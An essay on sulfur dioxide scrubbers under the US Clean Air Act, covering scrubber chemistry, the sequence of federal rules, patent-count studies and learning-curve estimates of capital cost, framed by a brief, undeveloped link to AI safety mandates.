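# Learning curves for sulfur dioxide scrubbers under the Clean Air Act, and what they suggest about AI safety mandates

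## How scrubbers work and what the Clean Air Act required

A scrubber, or flue-gas desulfurization (FGD) system, removes sulfur dioxide (SO₂) from a power plant's exhaust by bringing the gas into contact with an alkaline material, usually limestone. Burning coal turns most of its sulfur into SO₂, which irritates the eyes, nose and throat and is a main cause of acid rain. *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) attributes an average of 67 percent of American SO₂ emissions since 1970 to electricity generation. Few American plants had scrubbers before the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, gave utilities a reason to buy them.

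Two claims depend on which federal rules required utilities to buy scrubbers, since several did not. The first is that regulation, rather than government research funding, made scrubbers cheaper. The second is that governments could likewise lower the cost of AI safety techniques, the methods developers use to keep AI systems from causing harm, by requiring their use.

### Inside a wet limestone scrubber

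Most scrubbers are wet scrubbers that use limestone. The plant grinds the stone in a ball mill to particles of about 5 to 20 micrometers, then mixes the powder with water to make a slurry. Pumps lift the slurry to nozzles high in a tower, which spray it downward as fine droplets. The flue gas enters near the bottom, at 300 to 700 degrees Fahrenheit, and rises through the spray. The two streams run in opposite directions so that gas that has already lost most of its SO₂ meets the freshest slurry on its way out, which keeps absorption going all the way up the tower, according to *Wet and Dry Scrubbers for Acid Gas Control* (Sorrels, Baynham and colleagues, 2021), a chapter of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cost manual.

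In the droplets the SO₂ dissolves and forms an acid. Limestone hardly dissolves in plain water, but acid attacks it, so the pollutant itself sets off the reaction that captures it. The droplets fall into a tank at the bottom, where in most modern designs blowers force air through the liquid and the reaction runs to completion. Rubin, Yeh and colleagues (2004), in *Experience curves for power plant emission control technologies*, give the overall reaction:

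SO₂ + CaCO₃ + ½ O₂ + 2 H₂O → CaSO₄·2H₂O + CO₂

Sulfur dioxide reacts with limestone (calcium carbonate), oxygen and water to form gypsum and carbon dioxide. Based on molecular weights, each ton of SO₂ uses up about 1.6 tons of pure limestone and leaves about 2.7 tons of gypsum, so scrubbers produce large amounts of solid material. Most of the slurry goes back to the nozzles, and the plant draws off the rest and removes the water. The cleaned gas passes through a mist eliminator, which catches stray droplets, and some plants reheat it to protect the ducts and stack from corrosion.

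Older scrubbers had no blowers and relied on the oxygen already in the flue gas. They left a soft mixture of calcium sulfite and calcium sulfate that was hard to dry and had little practical value. When air is blown in, a technique called forced oxidation, about 90 percent of the product is gypsum, which wallboard makers will buy. EPA's fact sheet *Flue Gas Desulfurization* (2020) also reports that less scale builds up inside the absorber.

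Engineers judge a scrubber mainly by its removal efficiency, the share of incoming SO₂ that it removes. New wet systems can reach 99 percent, but the figure depends partly on how the operator runs the equipment. Limestone systems typically spray 40 to 100 gallons of slurry for every 1,000 cubic feet of gas. Spraying more removes more SO₂, but it also uses more limestone and raises operating costs. A rise in removal efficiency across the industry can therefore come from better designs, from operators running the equipment harder, or from both.

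A dry scrubber uses much less water than a wet one. In the most common type, the spray dryer, an atomizer sprays a concentrated slurry of lime into the hot gas. The water evaporates, the lime reacts with the SO₂, and a fabric filter downstream collects the dry powder. The plant has no wastewater to treat and can build the tower from ordinary carbon steel. Sorrels and colleagues report that the average spray dryer that removes more than 90 percent of the SO₂ cost $37 million to install, against $114 million for the average wet system, but wet systems usually serve larger plants, so the comparison overstates the savings. Spray dryers typically remove 85 to 95 percent of the SO₂ and suit coal with less than about 1.5 percent sulfur, and the plant can't sell the waste. Dry sorbent injection is cheaper still. The plant blows powder into the furnace or the ductwork, which typically removes 50 to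 70 percent of the SO₂.

### What a utility could do instead

A utility facing a limit on SO₂ had several ways to avoid installing a scrubber, and most of them cost less. It could buy coal with less sulfur, since the sulfur content of coal ranges from under 0.5 percent to over 5 percent by weight. It could also clean the coal before burning it, by crushing and wetting it so that the heavy, sulfur-bearing fragments sink. According to course materials from MIT OpenCourseWare, cleaning removes 20 to 40 percent of the sulfur, because it leaves behind whatever is chemically bound to the coal. Taylor and colleagues put the figure at under 30 percent for commercial methods.

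The remaining options removed no sulfur. A tall stack releases the gas high enough that it spreads out before it reaches the ground. With "intermittent controls", the operator cuts emissions only when the weather would trap them near the plant, for example by switching to cleaner fuel for a few days. Either can lower the concentration measured in the nearest town. Tall stacks probably made acid rain worse, because SO₂ that stays aloft longer has more time to turn into sulfuric acid.

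### The technology in 1971

London power stations used scrubbers between the wars, decades before the Clean Air Act. Taylor and colleagues date this use to 1926 and name the Battersea, Bankside and Fulham stations, while Rubin and colleagues date the earliest use at coal-burning plants to the early 1930s. Japanese utilities installed the first modern commercial-scale systems in the late 1960s. The equipment maker ABB claims the first commercial unit at an American utility, at Kansas Power & Light's Lawrence station in 1968, though the EPA manual dates the first American installations to the 1970s. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare materials, three scrubbers were operating in the United States by 1971. They removed about 75 percent of the SO₂ and broke down often.

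Engineers had not settled on a process either. In 1970 an expert panel considered 16 ways of treating stack gas, according to a mid-1970s report from the National Academies Press. When EPA held a meeting in Atlanta in November 1974 to review the field, the program covered 13 processes, 7 of which had not been on the panel's list. The expensive large-scale failures included a process that EPA had urged utilities to adopt, limestone injection into the boiler followed by a scrubber. Utilities had self-interested reasons to hesitate over scrubbers in these years, but their doubts were also reasonable.

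### The rules in order

None of the three early federal air pollution acts required plants to install scrubbers. The Air Pollution Control Act of 1955 funded research and left pollution control to the states. The Clean Air Act of 1963 let the federal government take legal action against polluters whose emissions crossed state lines, but the procedures were so cumbersome that they had little effect. The Air Quality Act of 1967 required the states to set their own standards for outdoor air. Drafts of that bill had contained national standards, which Taylor and colleagues interpret as an early hint to equipment makers that a national market was coming.

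The 1970 amendments ordered the newly formed EPA to set national limits on the concentration of SO₂ in outdoor air, without regard to cost or technical feasibility, and ordered each state to write a plan to bring its existing plants into compliance. Tall stacks could help plants meet a limit on concentration. According to Swift's *How Environmental Laws Work*, a legal history from 2001, over a dozen states wrote plans that let plants comply by building higher stacks, with EPA's permission. Taylor and colleagues describe the plans as stricter and find that almost all of them called for continuous reductions in emissions. Coal-burning utilities still wanted more flexibility. Environmental Law Reporter's *Big Rivers Electric Corp. v. EPA* (2011), the online copy of a 1975 article, describes a Kentucky case in which the Tennessee Valley Authority (a federally owned power company) and several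 other utilities argued that intermittent controls should count as "emissions limitations" under the Act. They lost, and utilities lost on the question again at the Supreme Court in 1976. After that, an existing plant under a strict state plan had to cut its emissions continuously, though it could still do so with cleaner coal.

EPA itself set the limits for new plants, called New Source Performance Standards. The first version, of December 1971, allowed a new or substantially modified coal plant to emit 1.2 pounds of SO₂ per million British thermal units (Btu) of heat in the fuel. American plants in the early 1970s burned coal with about 2.5 percent sulfur on average. If such coal yields 12,000 Btu per pound, a normal figure for bituminous coal, a million Btu takes about 83 pounds of coal, which contain 2.1 pounds of sulfur. Each pound of sulfur burns to two pounds of SO₂, so the plant would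 emit about 4.2 pounds and would have to remove 71 percent to meet the limit. Coal cleaning at its best would leave 2.5 pounds, about twice the limit. A working scrubber could meet the limit, but a plant could also meet it without any equipment by burning coal with 0.7 percent sulfur, which the industry called "compliance coal". The 1971 rule therefore made scrubbers necessary only for new plants that burned coal of ordinary or high sulfur content. That group was larger than it might seem, because low-sulfur coal was hard to get in the early 1970s.

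The utilities took this rule to court as well. The statute allowed EPA to demand only what a plant could achieve with the best system that "has been adequately demonstrated", taking cost into account, and the utilities argued that scrubbers had not been adequately demonstrated. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, decided the case in *Essex Chemical Corporation v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). In EPA's own tests, the full-scale scrubber already in service had come close to the 1.2-pound limit but had not met it. EPA also had data from prototypes and promises from manufacturers, some of whom guaranteed more than 80 percent removal at plants still under construction. The court found this evidence sufficient. The judges wrote that EPA could not rely on a "crystal ball inquiry", but that a standard "need not necessarily be routinely achieved within the industry prior to its adoption".

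In that ruling, the judges reviewed EPA's reasoning for the standard but did not themselves decide that scrubbers were reliable. A guarantee from a company selling scrubbers is also weak evidence of how well they will run. The utilities won on one issue, solid waste. EPA's own background document estimated that, for coal with 3 percent sulfur, a lime scrubber would produce about as much additional solid waste as the ash from burning the coal, and the court sent the standard back for the agency to explain why this was acceptable.

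The argument continued outside the courtroom. The National Academies Press report describes the commercial feasibility of scrubbers as "a matter of sharp dispute" between the utilities and EPA. American Electric Power, a large coal-burning utility, spent $3.5 million on a publicity campaign against scrubbers. Environmental Law Reporter's *Tall Stacks Versus Scrubbers* (2011), an online copy of a 1975 article, replied that scrubbers' record had improved markedly in six months and that their number had more than doubled in a year, to almost 100. That count included units that utilities had only planned or begun to build, so it is better evidence of what utilities expected to have to do than of how well the equipment worked.

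The 1977 amendments removed most of the ways a plant could comply without scrubbers. Congress barred states from giving credit for tall stacks and told EPA to rewrite the standard for new plants as a percentage reduction from uncontrolled emissions, a change that favored eastern producers of high-sulfur coal. The revised standard, issued in June 1979, kept the ceiling of 1.2 pounds and also required plants to remove 90 percent of their emissions, or as little as 70 percent if their final emissions stayed at or below 0.6 pounds. In 1978, a plant burning coal that gave off exactly 1.2 pounds untreated complied without any controls. Under the new rule it had to remove at least 70 percent of that, leaving no more than 0.36 pounds, and it could not meet this requirement by switching coal. The same appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, reviewed the rule in *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), and Swift quotes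 its conclusion that "utilities will have to employ some form of flue gas desulfurization". This was the only federal rule in the series that made scrubbers necessary at every plant it covered, but it covered only new plants, and utilities could keep running their old ones.

During the 1980s, members of Congress tried repeatedly to pass laws covering those old plants. One House bill, with over 80 co-sponsors, would have put scrubbers on the 50 largest utility plants, at an estimated cost of as much as $7 billion a year. A Senate compromise would have cost $4.4 to $6.1 billion a year. Eastern coal interests and the utilities blocked every attempt.

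The 1990 amendments passed because they dropped the demand for scrubbers. They capped national SO₂ emissions from power plants at 8.95 million tons a year, roughly half the 1980 level, and required each plant to hold a tradable permit for every ton it emitted. The program began in 1995 with the 263 dirtiest generating units and expanded in 2000 to nearly all units larger than 25 megawatts. A utility without enough permits paid $2,000 for each excess ton and lost permits the following year. Utilities could choose how to stay under the limit. *Electric Utility Phase I Acid Rain Compliance Strategies*, a report from the federal Energy Information Administration, covers six main strategies, including installing scrubbers and switching fuels. Congress slightly favored scrubbers by giving 2.1 million bonus permits to units that used them, but most utilities switched to different coal. New plants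 still had to meet the 1979 removal requirement as well.

| Year | Measure | Main demand | Did it make scrubbers necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955, 1963, 1967 | Early federal acts | Research money, limited federal powers, state planning | No |
| 1970 | Clean Air Act amendments | National limits on SO₂ in outdoor air; state plans for existing plants | No, cleaner coal could suffice |
| 1971 | First standard for new plants | At most 1.2 lb SO₂ per million Btu | Only for plants without low-sulfur coal |
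| 1977 | Clean Air Act amendments | A percentage-removal standard for new plants; no credit for tall stacks | Not until EPA wrote the standard |
| 1979 | Revised standard for new plants | 70 to 90 percent removal | Yes, at every new coal plant |
| 1980s | Failed acid rain bills | Scrubbers or stricter limits at old plants | No, Congress never passed them |
| 1990 | Clean Air Act amendments | One permit per ton, under a national ceiling | No, except at new plants under the 1979 rule |

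Congress made the 1990 ceiling permanent. By 2019, about 64 percent of American coal-fired generating capacity had scrubbers. The number of scrubbers in operation was falling, by 41 in the last year, because utilities were closing coal plants.

### Three terms for what governments did

A rule is *technology-forcing* when it demands performance that existing technology does not yet deliver reliably or cheaply. The 1971 limit was technology-forcing, at least for plants burning high-sulfur coal, because EPA adopted it when the scrubber in its own full-scale tests still fell short. The 1990 permit system hardly fits the definition, since a utility could comply by switching coal suppliers.

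*Demand-pull* is the incentive to innovate that comes from a market for the product, and regulation created the market for scrubbers. A company that designed a better scrubber in the 1970s could expect to sell it, and the number of American vendors grew from one to sixteen over the decade. The 1979 rule went further and practically guaranteed buyers for wet scrubbers at plants burning high-sulfur coal and for dry scrubbers at plants burning low-sulfur coal. Even a failed bill can have some of this effect. Taylor and colleagues note that the most serious of the failed bills, in 1987, led people in the industry to expect a large market for cheap, moderately efficient scrubbers at existing plants.

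*Technology-push* induces innovation by paying for research, development and demonstration. The best example is the test facility at the Tennessee Valley Authority's Shawnee power plant, where EPA paid the engineering firm Bechtel in 1972 to build three 10-megawatt prototype scrubbers. Hart and Kallas (2010), in *Alignment and Misalignment of Technology Push and Regulatory Pull*, credit the work there with showing that wet scrubbing could run well in practice, and EPA's wider research program with a process that vendors later sold around the world. Push and pull are hard to separate here, because EPA sped up its SO₂ research, on which spending peaked in fiscal year 1975, largely because utilities were still resisting scrubbers and the agency was unsure that its standard would survive further lawsuits.

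## Counting scrubber patents before and after the mandates

If the Clean Air Act gave companies a reason to design better scrubbers, inventors should have filed more scrubber patents once the rules arrived. Patents are only indirect evidence of invention, but researchers rely on them because data on company research spending, which is more direct evidence, are rarely available. Taylor and colleagues could not get spending data for a long enough period, and Popp (2001) points out in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* that national figures on air pollution research start only in 1972 and do not separate SO₂ from other pollutants. A patent has a date and a technical description, and the US Patent and Trademark Office grants one only for an invention that is new, useful and not obvious. Inventors usually file because they expect to sell something, so counting patents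 is a reasonable way to test whether a new market led to new inventions.

### Finding the scrubber patents

The Patent Office sorts patents by technology into numbered classes and subclasses, but it has no single category for scrubbers. Examiners search these classes for "prior art", the earlier inventions against which they judge a new application. Many researchers pick classes from the official manual. Taylor and colleagues instead interviewed the office's main examiner for SO₂ control and used the classes he searched in his own work. They found 2,681 relevant patents issued between 1887 and 1997.

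The classification goes back to 1790, so researchers can use this method to compare the decades before and after federal regulation. But scrubbers draw on several fields, so a search of the gas-cleaning classes can miss relevant inventions, such as an improved spray nozzle classified under nozzles, and include others that are of no use at a power plant.

For their second series, Taylor and colleagues searched patent titles and abstracts for keywords. They found 1,593 patents granted from 1975 to 1996 and discarded 356 as irrelevant. The remaining 1,237 came from 408 different classes, far more than a class-by-class search would be likely to cover. A keyword search misses patents that describe the technology in other words, and this one could not cover the years before the first federal standards. When the researchers compared both series with lists of patents from the leading scrubber vendors,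 both included a high share of the commercially relevant patents, and the keyword series included the higher share. Taylor's doctoral dissertation at Carnegie Mellon University, *The Influence of Government Actions on Innovative Activities* (2001), documents how both series were constructed.

Both series date each patent by the year the inventor filed the application, which is the earliest published date by which the invention must have existed. The Patent Office took about two years, on average, to grant a patent, so an inventor who filed in early 1978 would typically have received the patent in 1980. If the series used grant dates, that invention would look like a response to the June 1979 standard, which did not exist when the inventor filed.

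However, dating patents by when they were filed distorts both ends of the keyword series. The search began with patents granted in 1975, so it misses a patent filed in 1972 and granted in 1974, for example. As a result, the series starts too low and its early rise is too steep. The series also omits many applications from the mid-1990s that were still pending. Popp corrects for this in his own yearly index by scaling up the most recent years.

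### From four patents a year to at least 76

In the class-based series, inventors filed at most four SO₂ control patents a year until the late 1960s, although the federal government had funded research since 1955. Filings began to rise in 1967, the year Congress first considered national standards. After 1970 they never fell below 76 a year.

The method of counting is unlikely to explain a change that large. The cause is less certain, because federal research spending on SO₂ control also rose sharply in 1968, a year after filings began to increase. That order slightly favors regulation over spending as the cause, but a one-year gap is weak evidence. A regression of patents on both laws and spending is a stronger test.

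In the keyword series, filings declined gradually after 1978, with several peaks. The highest years were 1978, 1979, 1988 and 1992, the same four as in the class-based series. This agreement is reassuring, but the two series probably share many patents and so are not independent checks. All of these years except 1988 came with or soon after the 1977 amendments, the 1979 standard or the 1990 permit law. Economists who study patents generally read a sudden burst of filings in one field as a sign that something outside the companies has changed.

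### The 1988 peak and the law that failed

No new federal law on SO₂ took effect in or just before 1988. Taylor and colleagues attribute the 1988 peak in patents to the failed acid rain bill of 1987, and the industry experts they interviewed strongly supported this explanation. One version of the bill would have had the federal government subsidize the capital cost of installing scrubbers. A company that expected it to pass had good reason to file early for a patent on a cheap system that could be added to an old plant. EPA also moved its research money from wet scrubbers to cheaper dry systems because Congress was considering a program for existing plants.

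The interviews took place about a decade after the events, and people remember causes less reliably than dates. The federal government had also started a $2.5 billion program in December 1985 to share the cost of demonstrating cleaner coal technologies, which may have encouraged some patent filings. Still, expected regulation explains why the peak came in a year without a new rule, and EPA's change of plan, recorded at the time, shows that people in the field took the bills seriously.

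If the prospect of a law is enough to prompt inventions, a government might try to get them without the cost of compliance by threatening to regulate and never doing it. Taylor and colleagues call this "deliberate uncertainty" and doubt that it would last, because companies would eventually realize that the threat was empty. Inventors can also lose by guessing wrong about a future law. In the 1980s they expected a market for cheap dry scrubbers, but it disappeared when the 1990 law rewarded low-sulfur coal at most plants and highly effective wet scrubbers at a few. Taylor and colleagues would prefer standards that the government reviews on a fixed schedule, say every five years, so that companies can expect them to tighten as the technology improves.

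### Why inventors gave up on coal cleaning

Regulation also affected what inventors worked on. Taylor and colleagues split the keyword series into patents on treating coal before it burns and patents on scrubbers and related equipment. Patents on coal treatment multiplied in the early 1970s, when a utility could meet many limits with cleaner coal. Some of that growth is an artifact of the missing early grants, but they can't explain the steep fall after 1979, which came well inside the period the search covered.

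The 1979 standard explains the fall in coal cleaning patents well, since even its lowest removal requirement was more than twice what commercial cleaning could achieve. No plausible improvement in cleaning would have closed that gap, so companies had reason to spend their research budgets on scrubbers. Patenting fell even though public spending on coal cleaning research continued after 1979. *Control of SO2 emissions from power plants*, a companion paper by the same three researchers, concludes more generally that strict rules concentrate invention on certain technical pathways.

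Their evidence does not show that coal cleaning, the abandoned approach, was a bad one. Old plants could still have used cleaner coal. Yet patenting on coal cleaning did not recover even after the 1990 law let utilities choose their method. One likely reason is that railroad deregulation had by then made naturally low-sulfur coal much cheaper to ship from the West, which left little demand for cleaning high-sulfur coal.

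### Popp's smaller set of classes

Popp also searched by class but used only two small groups of subclasses, one for removing sulfur or its compounds from gas mixtures and one for turning SO₂ into elemental sulfur using carbon. Popp divided the grants into three periods, each starting two years after a major version of the Act to allow for the delay at the Patent Office. The Office granted an average of 74.9 patents a year from 1972 to 1978, 71.0 from 1979 to 1991, and 66.0 from 1992 to 1997.

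All three averages are below the lowest year after 1970 in the examiner's classes, so Popp's list was evidently narrower. But they are above the keyword series, which averages about 56 patents a year. Popp's subclasses probably include patents unrelated to power plants, since removing hydrogen sulfide from natural gas also fits the description of the first group. They also leave out coal cleaning and any scrubber part that examiners classified elsewhere.

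Despite these differences, Popp's averages and both of the other series suggest a slow decline after the late 1970s. Popp's average fell only 12 percent between the first and last periods, and averaging over as many as thirteen years hides any bursts. The result surprised Popp mainly because economic theory predicts more invention under tradable permits than under fixed standards.

The patent series differ for the early 1990s. Popp's yearly index, which includes only American applicants, has no upswing after the 1990 law, whereas 1992 is one of the four highest years in both series by Taylor and colleagues. This may be partly because their series also include foreign inventors.

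### Domestic and foreign rules

Most scrubber inventions came from the United States, Japan and Germany, which regulated at different times. Japan set its first emission limits in 1968, plant by plant, and Germany set strict limits for large plants in 1983. In *International innovation and diffusion of air pollution control technologies*, Popp (2006) used these differences in timing to compare how inventors responded to rules at home and abroad, for both SO₂ and nitrogen oxides. In all three countries, inventors responded to their own government's rules and hardly at all to foreign ones. The main exception was that Japanese inventors filed more patents when American rules tightened.

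That conclusion matters to anyone who hopes that one country's mandate will lead to invention elsewhere. Dekker, Vollebergh and colleagues (2009) dispute part of it in *Inciting Protocols*. They studied two treaties on sulfur emissions, signed in Helsinki in 1985 and in Oslo in 1994, which Germany joined and the United States and Japan did not. For 15 countries, they separated the first patent on each invention, which inventors usually file at home, from later patents on it in other countries.

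In the three years up to the Helsinki signing, first filings in the countries that signed were more than double what the researchers' model predicted without the treaty. German inventors kept filing after their own law took effect, apparently because neighboring countries were about to need the same equipment. The estimate depends heavily on Germany, which produced 80 percent of the inventions in the signatory countries, but a smaller increase remained when the researchers left Germany out. Because the German law and the treaty were only two years apart, the researchers cannot determine precisely how much each contributed. The separate effect of the German law disappeared when they assumed that inventors had reacted three years ahead of the treaty instead of two. They found no such increase before the Oslo treaty.

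The evidence on later filings is more consistent. Inventors took out roughly 30 percent more patents in the signatory countries before Helsinki and well over 50 percent more before Oslo. Both Popp and Dekker's group may therefore be largely right. Rules at home seem to have had the most influence on how much people invented, while expected rules abroad influenced where they sought patent protection and sometimes prompted new work.

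### Ways to misread the counts

Counting patents gives each one equal weight, though a few are extremely valuable and many have almost no commercial value. Company surveys suggest that firms eventually use 40 to 60 percent of the inventions in their patent applications. Taylor and colleagues therefore compare counts between years and draw no conclusion from the total. This works as long as the mix of good and bad patents stays about the same, which is hard to check.

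Inventors may also become more or less willing to patent. Over the long run, American companies obtained fewer patents per dollar of research, and economists disagree about whether new ideas had become harder to find or companies had lost interest in patenting them. Popp's yearly index measures SO₂ patents as a share of all successful applications, so a general change in willingness to patent cancels out. But when patenting surges in other fields, the share for scrubbers falls even if scrubber inventors are as busy as before.

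Counts from different countries are even harder to compare. Japanese inventors had to file a separate patent for every claim, while inventors elsewhere could put several claims in one patent. Dekker and colleagues cite an estimate that this multiplied Japanese filings by about five. They counted 933 Japanese inventions, 483 German and 460 American. Dividing the Japanese count by five gives 187, which moves Japan from first place to third.

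Foreign applicants also make the American counts harder to interpret. In Dekker and colleagues' data, over a third of the SO₂ patents filed in the United States protected inventions first filed in another country. Some of those inventors were probably responding to German or Japanese rules. The same data show that the growth in new inventions in the mid-1990s was mainly Japanese, so the 1992 peak is weaker evidence that the American permit system affected invention than its date suggests.

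The largest errors come from the choice of patent classes. In 1996 the economists Jean Lanjouw and Ashoka Mody published a study of nine environmental fields, in which patenting followed spending on pollution control by about two years. Taylor and colleagues found that the classes the study used for industrial air pollution missed almost 94 percent of the patents they had identified by keyword. Their keyword series includes coal cleaning, which a study of air pollution equipment might reasonably leave out, so 94 percent may overstate the error. Still, a list of classes that misses most patents on SO₂ control, one of the best-known pollution technologies, is a poor guide to whether regulation leads to invention.

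Even careful researchers get different patent counts. Dekker and colleagues compared their yearly keyword counts with Popp's class-based ones and found correlations of 0.83 for Germany, 0.59 for the United States and 0.47 for Japan. The American correlation means that one series accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other. The jump around 1970 and the collapse of coal cleaning are large enough to be credible despite this disagreement, but a single year's peak might not be.

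Patent counts are therefore good evidence that people began inventing scrubbers in earnest when a national market was coming, and that they dropped a technology when it no longer satisfied the rules. But the counts are not evidence that scrubbers became cheaper. A patent for a simpler absorber counts the same as one for an expensive extra stage, and neither includes a price. Better operator training can also lower costs without producing a patent. Popp matched patents to the records of individual plants and found that patents from the 1990s improved removal efficiency more than earlier ones did, even though the Patent Office granted fewer of them each year.

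## Fitting a learning curve to scrubber capital costs

The main evidence that scrubbers became cheaper is a learning curve, a fitted relation between the cost of a technology and the total amount installed. Rubin, Taylor and colleagues (2004) estimated in *Learning curves for environmental technology and their importance for climate policy analysis* that the capital cost of a scrubber (the cost of building it) fell 11 percent each time world scrubber capacity doubled. Climate modelers soon used the result to project the cost of capturing carbon dioxide at power plants. The reliability of this estimate depends on where the cost figures came from and what else was changing at the time.

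### The formula

The idea comes from aircraft manufacturing. In 1936 the engineer T. P. Wright reported that the labor needed to build a given model of airplane fell 20 percent with every doubling of the number built, as Yeh and Rubin (2011), in *Uncertainties in Technology Experience Curves for Energy-Economic Models*, recount. Wright's equation, applied to scrubbers, is:

y = a·x^(−b)

Here y is the cost of a new scrubber per kilowatt (kW) of the power plant it serves, and x is the total capacity of the plants fitted with scrubbers so far. The constant a is the cost when x equals one unit, such as one gigawatt (GW). The exponent b sets how quickly the cost falls. Taking logarithms gives log y = log a − b·log x, which is a straight line with slope −b, so researchers can estimate b with ordinary linear regression.

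The exponent b determines how much the cost falls when x doubles. The new cost is a·(2x)^(−b), which equals 2^(−b) times the old one, so every doubling reduces the cost by the same fraction. The factor 2^(−b) is called the progress ratio, and the fractional reduction, 1 − 2^(−b), is the learning rate. A learning rate of 11 percent corresponds to a progress ratio of 0.89 and a b of about 0.17.

### Pricing the same scrubber in different years

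The price of a scrubber depends on the size of the plant, the sulfur content of its coal and the share of the SO₂ the scrubber has to remove, so researchers can't measure learning just by plotting what utilities paid each year. If utilities in 1985 were buying scrubbers for higher-sulfur coal than in 1975, the average price could have risen even while comparable scrubbers were getting cheaper.

Rubin and colleagues avoided this problem by using design studies, in which engineers estimate what a specified scrubber would cost to build with current designs. The Tennessee Valley Authority published a series of them in the 1970s and 1980s, and the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund, began a similar series in the mid-1980s. Each organization kept its assumptions nearly constant from one study to the next. Rubin's team used a computer model of a power plant to adjust for the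 small differences, and a price index for chemical plant construction to remove inflation. Every cost in the final series is for a wet limestone scrubber that removes 90 percent of the SO₂ at a 500-megawatt (MW) plant burning coal with 3.5 percent sulfur.

They then paired each cost with the world's scrubber capacity one year before the study came out, because engineers usually collect their data about a year before they present it. They chose world capacity, most of it in the United States, Germany and Japan, because vendors and designs crossed borders. American buyers could learn from foreign plants, and they used the early Japanese units as benchmarks, even though Popp found that inventors respond mainly to rules at home. Using American capacity alone would have given a different slope for the same costs, because it doubled a different number of times over those years.

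### What an 11 percent learning rate means in dollars

The series starts in 1976 at $254 per kW in 1997 dollars, or $127 million for the standard plant. The fitted learning rate is 11 percent and the R² is 0.79, so the line accounts for 79 percent of the variation in the logarithm of cost. After six doublings of capacity, a 64-fold increase, the formula gives a cost of about $126 per kW.

| Doublings | Capacity, as a multiple of the start | Cost per kW | Saving from the latest doubling |
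|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $254 | – |
| 1 | 2 | $226 | $28 |
| 2 | 4 | $201 | $25 |
| 3 | 8 | $179 | $22 |
| 4 | 16 | $159 | $20 |
| 5 | 32 | $142 | $18 |
| 6 | 64 | $126 | $16 |

These figures are calculated from the formula and are not actual prices paid. The sixth doubling saves a little over half as much per kilowatt as the first and takes 32 times as much new construction. *Use of experience curves to estimate the future cost of power plants* (Rubin, Yeh and colleagues, 2007) puts worldwide scrubber capacity at roughly 100 GW after the first 25 years. If the six doublings had ended there, a seventh would have required another 100 GW to save $14 per kW.

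A learning rate of 11 percent is unremarkable for an energy technology. Rubin and colleagues reviewed the literature in 2004 and found rates from −14 percent, where costs rose, to 34 percent, with a median of 16 percent. Their own estimate for equipment that controls nitrogen oxides was 12 percent. They conclude that a technology people buy only because the law requires it can get cheaper about as fast as one they buy by choice.

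The design studies also contain projected operating costs, which fell 40 percent in 13 years and imply a learning rate of 22 percent. The researchers consider this rate rough because it takes decades of running a plant to check a projection of its operating costs.

### Five data points

*Estimating the Future Trends in the Cost of CO2 Capture Technologies* (2006), which Rubin's team wrote for the International Energy Agency's greenhouse gas program (IEAGHG), fits the curve in its scrubber chart to five points, dated 1976, 1980, 1982, 1990 and 1995. An R² of 0.79 is much weaker evidence with five points than with fifty. If the 11 percent estimate rests on the same five, the usual regression formulas give a 95 percent confidence interval for the learning rate of roughly 1 to 20 percent. The data are decent evidence that costs fell, but they leave the rate very uncertain. Rubin and colleagues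 list the small number of observations as a source of uncertainty.

The estimate also changes when the same team recalculates it. The text of the IEAGHG report gives 13 percent for scrubbers, with costs in 2000 dollars, while its summary table gives 11 percent. The new base year can't explain the difference, because converting from 1997 to 2000 dollars multiplies every cost by the same number and doesn't change the slope. Six doublings would bring the cost down to $110 at 13 percent, compared with $126 at 11 percent.

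The choice of price index can matter more, because inflation was high in the late 1970s and different indexes measure it differently. If the index overstated inflation by one percentage point a year between 1976 and 1995, the 1976 scrubber would really have cost about $210, and the fall to $126 over six doublings would be a learning rate of 8 percent rather than 11. Errors in the design studies could have the same effect. An estimate 10 percent too high at the start and one 10 percent too low at the end would also make a true rate of 8 percent look like 11.

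### Estimates and prices

The costs in this series are engineers' estimates for a standard plant, not amounts that utilities paid. Rubin and colleagues say the capital estimates were checked against the cost of plants built at different times, which cannot be done for projections of operating costs. This makes a large error unlikely, though utilities' reported spending on their own scrubbers is a separate test.

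Another difficulty is that the series measures the cost to the buyer, which includes the vendor's profit. American vendors multiplied during the 1970s, and competition can lower prices even when production costs don't change. If a vendor with costs of $200 per kW cut its price from $254 to $226 to keep a customer, the drop would match the formula's prediction for one doubling, even though no learning had occurred. In the 1960s the Boston Consulting Group found that prices often lag behind costs early in a product's life and then fall faster than costs once competitors arrive. Rubin and colleagues concede that competition may have contributed. They still attribute most of the decline to better technology, because Taylor's history of the industry documents specific improvements, such as simpler absorbers, better materials and tighter control of the chemistry. Their judgment is reasonable, but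 it can't be checked from the curve alone.

The method probably understates scrubbers' success. It holds removal constant at 90 percent, so the curve does not capture the added benefit of later designs that remove more.

### Costs rose before they fell

The fit starts in 1976, and costs had been rising before then. According to Yeh and Rubin, the cost of early installations rose as much as fivefold as engineers redesigned them to run reliably, and it began to fall only in the 1980s, after a decade of experience. Estimates from the late 1960s, made with almost no corrosion data, had assumed that scrubbers could use inexpensive materials and that the remaining unknowns would be easy to control. The estimates rose after pilot plants and the first commercial units had problems with corrosion, scale and solids disposal. Rubin and colleagues (2007) also report an initial cost increase for scrubbers,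 which they attribute to the poor performance of early designs, and they warn that published learning rates often leave such increases out.

The factor of five probably exaggerates how much real costs rose. The earliest figures are estimates for equipment that hardly anyone had built at full scale, so part of the increase comes from correcting bad forecasts. IEAGHG also labels two of the early estimates as for plants of 200 MW and 1,000 MW, with removal rates of 80 to 90 percent, so they are not quite comparable. Still, a utility that used those forecasts to budget for a scrubber in 1972 would have faced the whole difference.

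The slope therefore depends heavily on where the curve starts. If costs peaked near the 1976 figure of $254 after a fivefold rise, they began at around $50. A curve from there to $126 would show costs more than doubling, which is a negative learning rate. Starting when costs begin to fall gives a higher rate. For example, if the cost stayed at $254 for two doublings and then fell to $126 over the next four, the learning rate would average 11 percent over all six doublings but 16 percent over the last four.

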